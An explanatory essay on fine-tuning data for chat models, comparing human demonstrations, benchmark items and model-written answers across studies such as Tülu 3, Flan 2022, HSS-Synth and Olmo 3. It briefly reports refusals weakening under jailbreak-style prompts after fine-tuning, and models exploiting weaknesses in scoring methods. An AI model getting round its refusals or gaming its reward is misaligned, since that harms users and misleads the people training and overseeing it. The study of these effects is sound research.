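GPT-4's solutions could be better or more detailed, so Ren and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording. They had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and separated the versions by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the more predictable versions and 23.1% after training on the less predictable ones. The gap was much smaller on common-sense questions (72.2% against 70.2%). Training on longer step-by-step algebra solutions from GPT-4 gave only 23.9%, so more detail wasn't an advantage in itself.

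The researchers also had Mistral write the solutions and told GPT-4 to correct the errors with as few changes as possible. Although these solutions were shorter than GPT-4's own, training on them gave Mistral an algebra score of 31.4%, slightly higher than training on GPT-4's did.

Answers in wording familiar to the model can still be poor training data if their reasoning is bad. Training on Mistral's own answers to common-sense questions, filtered to keep only those with the correct final choice, gave a score of 58.6%, compared with 68.0% for human answers. Many of the selected answers had reached the right choice by unsound reasoning.

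The paraphrase test also has a weakness, since a more surprising paraphrase may be clumsier or less clear. And both models had already been fine-tuned as chatbots, which may be why other chatbots' prose was familiar to them. Harada and colleagues started from base models, so their finding that predictable data raised scores most is useful support. Still, the effect can't be decisive for open-ended requests, because LIMA and OpenAssistant produced popular models for these from mostly human text.

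### Consistency when a question is reworded

Training data can also affect whether a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, measured this for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and ten versions of it, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. The table shows results for the base model and the four most relevant versions.

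| Training data | Spread in MMLU accuracy (points) | Same fact for reworded prompts | Same label for reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.6 | 81.9% | 84.7% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 0.2 | 84.1% | 86.9% |
| Flan V2 | 0.3 | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| Dolly | 0.5 | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| OpenAssistant | 1.1 | 80.5% | 85.6% |

The first column of figures shows the difference between the best and worst accuracy across three wordings of the instruction, so lower is better. The second uses paraphrased factual statements, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". The third covers classification tasks such as inference and paraphrase detection.

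The task collections made the model slightly more consistent than the demonstrations did. For the factual prompts, Fierro and colleagues treat a change from the base model as meaningful only if it exceeds 1.4 points, and of the four datasets, only Super-NaturalInstructions produced a change that large. Flan V2 did best on reworded classification items, perhaps partly because the collection includes the same kinds of task.

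Perhaps both collections make the model better at multiple-choice questions, so that the exact instruction matters less. FLAN presents each dataset through ten templates, which might also teach a model to ignore wording, but that would not explain why training on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has one definition per task, gives an even smaller spread on MMLU.

Fierro and colleagues examined the models' internal representations for another explanation. In all ten tuned versions, the representation of a subject, such as a person's name, contained more information related to that subject than it did in the base model. Models that gave less consistent factual answers, including the one trained on OpenAssistant, seemed worse at extracting the right attribute from that information.

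Consistency also has limited value, because a model that gives the same wrong birthplace for every wording of a question is still perfectly consistent.

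## Should the two be combined, and can model-written answers replace them?

Since demonstrations and benchmark items teach different habits, training on both might give a model the strengths of each. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the model trained on the human mixture nearly matched the Flan V2 model on MMLU but scored well below the OpenAssistant model on AlpacaEval. The mixture consisted mostly of benchmark items, though, and a different balance might have worked better.

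### Mixing sources in Flan 2022

To test what belongs in a mixture, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter T5 on the full Flan 2022 collection, then on versions that each lacked one component. The scores below are for requests without solved examples. The collection includes the familiar tasks, but not MMLU or BBH.

| Training data | Familiar tasks | Step-by-step reasoning | MMLU | BBH |
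|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 73.8 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 26.2 |
| Without answers that spell out reasoning | 73.3 | 28.8 | 47.5 | 18.2 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 18.4 |
| Without tuned weights for each source | 71.2 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 15.1 |
| Without few-shot requests | 72.5 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 27.6 |

The answers that spell out their reasoning are the ingredient most like a demonstration, because people wrote the explanations. Removing these answers lowered BBH scores by eight points and hardly affected familiar tasks. Including reversed tasks raised MMLU scores by almost nine points but made no difference on familiar tasks. Reversed tasks may help because they make the model write a whole question or review instead of a label, but the experiment doesn't show why.

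The benefit of few-shot requests is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Without them, the model did slightly better on two of the four columns. Their value is clearer when the test request itself contains solved examples, where the MMLU score was 52.4 with few-shot training and 38.7 without it. Scores peaked with anywhere from 10% to 90% few-shot requests, and every mixture in that range beat training on only one form of request.

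Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from an equally weighted mixture. Removing the original FLAN data lowered the score on familiar tasks by 9.6 points and on MMLU by 1.6. Removing Super-NaturalInstructions, which has by far the most tasks, lowered MMLU by only half a point and raised the score on familiar tasks by one point. The number of tasks in a source is therefore a poor guide to how much weight to give it.

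Adding tasks can also lower scores. On familiar tasks, scores peaked at about 200 training tasks and then declined, although larger models peaked later and lost less. MMLU scores kept rising up to the full 1,836 tasks for every model except the smallest.

Apart from the written reasoning, these experiments only mix benchmarks with other benchmarks. Longpre and colleagues expected that human feedback on answers would add to the benefits of a task collection, but they didn't test this, partly because most such feedback data was private.

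### The mixture in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 shows how much of each kind of data a later developer used. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and published all the training data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) list 939,344 requests in the fine-tuning mixture, including 100,000 from Aya, a multilingual set that volunteers wrote or edited. The table groups the sources by who wrote the answers.

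| Source | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 benchmark items | 89,982 | 9.6% |
| No Robots and OpenAssistant demonstrations | 16,632 | 1.8% |
| Aya | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| WildChat: users' requests, GPT-4's answers | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| New model-written mathematics, code and precise instructions | 284,919 | 30.3% |
| Existing mathematics and code sets, mostly model-written | 221,588 | 23.6% |
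| Safety data, mostly model-written | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Other (mainly questions on scientific papers and tables) | 15,240 | 1.6% |

Human demonstrations and benchmark items make up about 22% of the records, and nearly half of that comes from Aya. No Robots and OpenAssistant, the general demonstration sets, together make up less than 2% of the records.

Even these shares overstate how much the benchmark items influence training. Lambert and colleagues weight every answer token equally, so a record with a long answer counts for more. *How Far Can Camels Go?* reports that Flan V2's answers averaged about 31 tokens. If the other answers in Tülu 3 average 300 tokens, which is a guess, benchmark items supply about 1% of the answer tokens.

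The team had no general preference for human answers. It kept existing answers written by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to replace answers from weaker models. It did care where the requests came from. For example, it chose WildChat over ShareGPT because ShareGPT users had shared their conversations without agreeing to their use in training.

To test the final mixture, the team removed one type of data at a time and retrained the eight-billion-parameter model. One benchmark, IFEval, uses requirements that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

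| Data removed | Largest effect | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.1 |
| WildChat | AlpacaEval, 12.4 to 7.5 | 58.9 |
| Safety data | Safety, 93.1 to 74.7 | 58.0 |
| New model-written data | IFEval, 72.8 to 53.6 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics data | GSM8K, 76.2 to 64.1 | 58.2 |

Each removal mainly hurt the skill that the data was meant to teach. This suggests that a developer can add data for one skill to a mixture without losing much elsewhere. However, the gain on IFEval was large partly because the new data covers the 25 types of requirement that the benchmark defines. None of the four experiments removed Flan V2, No Robots or OpenAssistant, so they can't show whether this older data still helped.

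Average scores improved as the team used more of the mixture, but TruthfulQA scores fell. Schulman's argument about unfamiliar facts predicts something like this, although the team didn't test that explanation.

The requests from the demonstrations were used again in preference tuning, which followed supervised fine-tuning and trains a model to give a better answer a higher probability relative to a worse one. The pool of requests for this stage included all 16,632 from No Robots and OpenAssistant, with new answers from models. Preference tuning raised the eight-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate from 12.4% to 33.5%, a far larger change than any data removal had caused. The requests that people wrote were therefore still useful when models wrote the answers.

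### How models write training data

The simplest method is to show a model a few examples and ask for another. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) started from 15 examples that took people about an hour to write. It showed a language model three examples at a time, each with an instruction and its answer, and had the model write a fourth. After filtering, this produced 68,478 examples. A model then rephrased the instructions in freer language, which increased the total to 240,670.

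The 240,670 records took an hour of human work, or about 0.015 seconds each. Models trained on them still rivalled models trained on human-curated task collections, including on AlpacaEval.

Models asked for thousands of examples tend to repeat themselves. To make Tülu 3's data more varied, Lambert and colleagues used about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. They asked GPT-4o to write a problem suited to each person. GPT-4o then solved the mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the programming problems. The researchers also wrote 33 precise instructions by hand and used them to produce 29,980 requests with answers.

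A person can also edit a model's draft. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on Llama 3, describes using this method for the data that trained the model to discuss images. Annotators corrected answers written by earlier versions of the model, which Meta says increased the quantity and quality of their work. Meta also had a language model rewrite existing data to vary the instructions and improve the wording of the answers, and it made new examples by turning text questions and tables into images. The image training data thus combined human writing, older data and model output, sometimes in the same record.

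### Human and model answers to the same requests

A fair comparison of human and model writers requires keeping the requests the same. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, did this with Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees. They made three versions: one with the employees' answers, one with a Llama 3.1 model's answers to all the requests, and one with the requests divided among several companies' models. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version.

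The models' answers were about three times as long as the employees', averaging 243 against 79. They were also more alike, scoring 80 on a scale where 100 means the answers share no phrases, compared with 89 for the human answers. Differences in meaning were much smaller, perhaps because a factual question allows only a limited number of different answers.

The table shows the results for the eight-billion-parameter model. The first column of figures gives the perplexity of its new answers, measured by the same model before this training. Low perplexity means the answers were close to what the original model would have written. The second column measures how strongly the model, when acting as a judge, favours summaries by its original version, with zero meaning no bias.

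| Answers in the training data | Perplexity of new answers | Bias towards its own summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 | 0.258 |
| One Llama model's | 1.26 | 0.193 |
| Several models' | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| Employees' | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Training on one model's answers made the output slightly more predictable, and training on several models' answers reversed this. It also produced a model that predicted human text better than the one trained on a single model's answers. A developer who replaces human writers can therefore recover some of the lost variety by using more than one model, though the employees' answers had a much larger effect.

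The drop in bias may be less of an improvement than it appears. The human summaries in the test were the original reference summaries for CNN/DailyMail articles, and earlier studies found that these read badly. A judge that prefers a model's summary to one of them may be right. After training on employees' answers, the smaller judge chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time. It could have become fairer or just worse at telling good summaries from bad.

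Schaffelder and Gatt also found that the loss of safety from further training depends on who writes the answers. They gave the models harmful questions together with text designed to get around their refusals. Training weakened refusals with every kind of data, but models trained on employees' answers often gave harmful replies of poor quality, which would be harder to act on, while those trained on model-written answers kept the quality high. Across four versions of the eight-billion-parameter model, 39% of all responses were both harmful and well written. The version trained on one small model's answers produced 36% of these, compared with an equal share of 25%.

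The models in these experiments already had chat training, and the researchers updated only a small set of added parameters. A base model, which has no refusals to lose, could behave differently. Dolly also represents human writing poorly, since training on OpenAssistant's longer answers produced a much more popular model. Another language model graded the quality and harmfulness of the responses.

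### Which tasks do people still answer better?

Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) report separate scores for many kinds of request in *Eye of Judgement*. Their benchmark, POLLUX, has 2,100 requests in Russian, and experts graded answers by people and by seven models on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 2. People's answers averaged 1.553, almost the same as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.542) and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (1.534).

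The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 1.70 | 1.18 |
| Translation between English and Russian | 1.74 | 1.43 |
| Playing a character informally | 1.63 | 1.45 |
| Literary writing | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Summarising | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| Advice | 1.52 | 1.71 |
| Recommendations | 1.39 | 1.65 |

People did better than every model on 10 of the 25 tasks with human scores. Replacing human writers with models in late 2024 would therefore have improved the average answer to a request for advice in Russian but made the average story or translation worse. All seven models date from 2024, and newer ones may well have closed some of these gaps, especially in problem solving. The scores also measure only the answers, and a model trained on better answers won't necessarily improve by the same amount.

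### Generated data against other generated data

By 2026, researchers were mostly comparing one way of generating data with another. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, made a training set for the humanities and social sciences, where answers are hard to check. Their method starts with human writing from the web:

1. Filters and a language model select documents on suitable subjects. The model grades each one on 12 criteria written by experts, such as coherence, depth of knowledge and emotional content, then cleans up the best.
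2. The model writes a request to which the document would be a good answer, including a description of the person asking.
3. It answers the request without seeing the document. If this answer differs too much from the document, the request is probably unclear, and the researchers discard it.
4. It answers again with the document in view, so that it can use the facts, the tone and some of the wording. This second answer goes into the training set.

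They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base on about 230,000 of these records and compared it with versions trained on 14 other datasets. The version trained on WebR-Pro, which also rewrites web documents, came closest. Bonito generates items from benchmark-style templates, and LongForm writes requests to fit existing documents. Language models graded the writing tests in the table. The social tests have correct answers, and the knowledge test is MMLU.

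| Training data | Writing | Social understanding | Knowledge | Average, 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.0 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| LongForm | 21.2 | 35.3 | 76.9 | 37.6 |
| Bonito | 22.9 | 72.9 | 75.8 | 44.4 |
| WildChat | 32.4 | 63.3 | 77.0 | 51.7 |
| WebR-Pro | 49.5 | 66.6 | 77.1 | 55.5 |
| HSS-Synth | 60.0 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 57.8 |
| Alibaba's own chat version | 64.5 | 66.6 | 74.9 | 60.7 |

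Bonito has the best score on social questions and one of the worst on writing, the same pattern seen earlier with task collections. The form of the data evidently matters even when a model writes all of it. Knowledge scores hardly changed with any dataset, which fits the view that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model presents information it already has.

The comparison doesn't test human answers against model answers, because models wrote at least part of every rival dataset. Even WildChat, which Peng and colleagues class as "human-crafted", pairs human requests with ChatGPT's answers. The models behind these datasets also differed in age and ability. HSS-Synth could owe some of its lead to better writing by Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that generated it, but not all, because the researchers used the same model to recreate LongForm, which did worst.

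Peng and colleagues compared three kinds of training answer. The best were those the model wrote with a web document to refer to, while the web documents themselves were unsuitable. People's writing on the web still supplied much of the content, but it wasn't in the form of a reply.

Generating the data took 2,400 hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs $4,800, or about two cents a record, compared with $10 to $37 for a human demonstration that takes 20 minutes.

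### When imitation stops helping

A better model's answers can also stop being useful. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute's next family of open models. Some of these models write out long reasoning before they answer, and their fine-tuning data includes long reasoning that models wrote.

Ettinger and colleagues further trained a seven-billion-parameter model that had finished this fine-tuning, using answers written by Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B is much stronger, averaging 83.2 over ten benchmarks against the smaller model's 70.3. Yet after the further training, the smaller model's average fell to 64.5, and its score dropped on all ten benchmarks. The team suspects that the new answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from.

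The same answers helped in preference tuning. The team paired each one with an answer from a tiny, 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and trained the model to favour the better of the two, which raised its average to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers when training on the good answers alone no longer helped.

Human demonstrations have the same limit, which Meta reached when its fine-tuned model began to write answers as good as its annotators'. In both cases, developers then used methods in which the model writes its own answers and something else grades them.

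### Benchmark problems with automatic checks

Benchmark items are well suited to what Lambert and colleagues call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem and receives a reward only if a program finds its final answer correct. Here is an invented problem in the style of GSM8K: "A baker makes 48 rolls and sells half in the morning and 15 in the afternoon. How many are left?" The benchmark stores the answer, 9, so a program can compare the model's answer with it.

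The model writes several solutions, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ. A program takes the last number from each and compares it with 9. Suppose that three solutions are right and that the other five give 33 because they forget the morning's sales. The right ones get a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0. In simplified form, the training signal for solution $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

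$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j.$$

The average is 0.375, so each right solution has a signal of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to the next problem.

In supervised fine-tuning, a reference answer of "9" would have taught the model to reply with a bare number. Here the model never imitates the reference answer. It can write a solution of any length in its usual wording, and the stored answer is used only to decide whether to reinforce that solution. Benchmark answers were poor examples for a chatbot because they are short, but their shortness also makes them easy for a program to check.

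If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues therefore had their seven-billion-parameter reasoning model try each problem eight times before training, and removed the problems it solved six or more times (over 62.5%). How long a benchmark stays useful now depends on the model, because each improvement in the model leaves fewer problems of suitable difficulty.

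Errors in benchmarks have different effects here too. On the question about 14 bags of cookies, whose stored answer is 2, a model that always answers 14 gets zero reward every time, which does no harm. But if it sometimes misreads the question and answers 2, training rewards the misreading. Training can also reward guessing on items with few possible answers. On a yes, maybe or no question like the violin item, a model that guesses is right a third of the time, and training then reinforces whatever poor reasoning preceded the guess.

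In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning came last and its gains were modest. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 76.2 on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning, 84.3 after preference tuning, and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. This last stage raised its average over all tests only from 64.7 to 65.1, and left the 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score at 93.5. The training problems included grade-school mathematics, so the smaller model's GSM8K gain came partly from practice on similar problems.

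Olmo 3 extended the method to more kinds of request. Its mathematics problems came from other researchers' collections, and its programming problems came with test cases that a program could run. For general chat, it used requests from WildChat and Tülu 3, plus college-level exam questions that subject experts had written and answered. A language model graded the chat answers.

Users' requests needed some filtering because WildChat contains a great deal of role-play. In an early version of the chat data, one character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times among 57,819 samples. The team limited each character to ten appearances.

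When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on precise, IFEval-style instructions, scores rose on IFEval but fell on AlpacaEval. Training on a mix of mathematics, code, instructions and chat avoided this trade-off. The reward in each subject was lower than with training on that subject alone, but benchmark results were as good or better. The team suggests that the mix makes it harder for the model to exploit weaknesses in any one scoring method.

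Model-written answers also shift much of the expense from writers to computing. The solutions averaged over 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team used 20 groups of chips to generate solutions and eight to train on them.

### Hard requests and rubrics from experts

Open-ended requests have no stored answer to check against, so developers increasingly pay experts to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In the Mercor project that Josh Dzieza described, experts wrote a rubric for each request as well as an ideal answer, which is the older form of this work.

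Suppose the request is for a letter disputing a hospital bill. An invented rubric might give three points for identifying the disputed charge, two for asking for an itemised bill and one for a polite tone. If $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the letter meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A letter that meets the first two criteria but is rude gets 5/6, or about 0.83. A model judge can apply the rubric to any number of attempts, whereas the ideal answer is a single example to imitate. A different letter that is just as good also gets full marks under the rubric, but the supervised fine-tuning loss would penalize it for differing from the example.

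POLLUX shows how much work it takes to write good requests and criteria, although Martynov and colleagues wrote theirs to test models. Panels of experts in fields such as law, journalism and literature first proposed criteria for their own kinds of text. Five researchers then compared 22 of the most general ones in all 231 possible pairs and merged those that seemed to measure the same thing. The final system has 66 criteria, ranging from those that apply to any text to those for a single task. Most have three grades (inadequate, acceptable and excellent), each with a written rule.

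The experts also wrote every request without copying from books or the internet, so that no model could have seen the text before. Each request took about two hours to write, not counting an answer, and reviewers sent 16% back for revision. At the project's rate of $10.73 an hour, the 2,100 requests cost at least $45,000.

A rubric can influence far more text than an expert could write. Peng and colleagues used their 12 criteria to select the documents behind some 230,000 records. But the result also depends on the judge that applies the criteria, and model judges can favour long answers or text like their own. If a rubric omits something that matters, such as whether the hospital letter gives the right deadline, a model's score won't improve when it gets that right.
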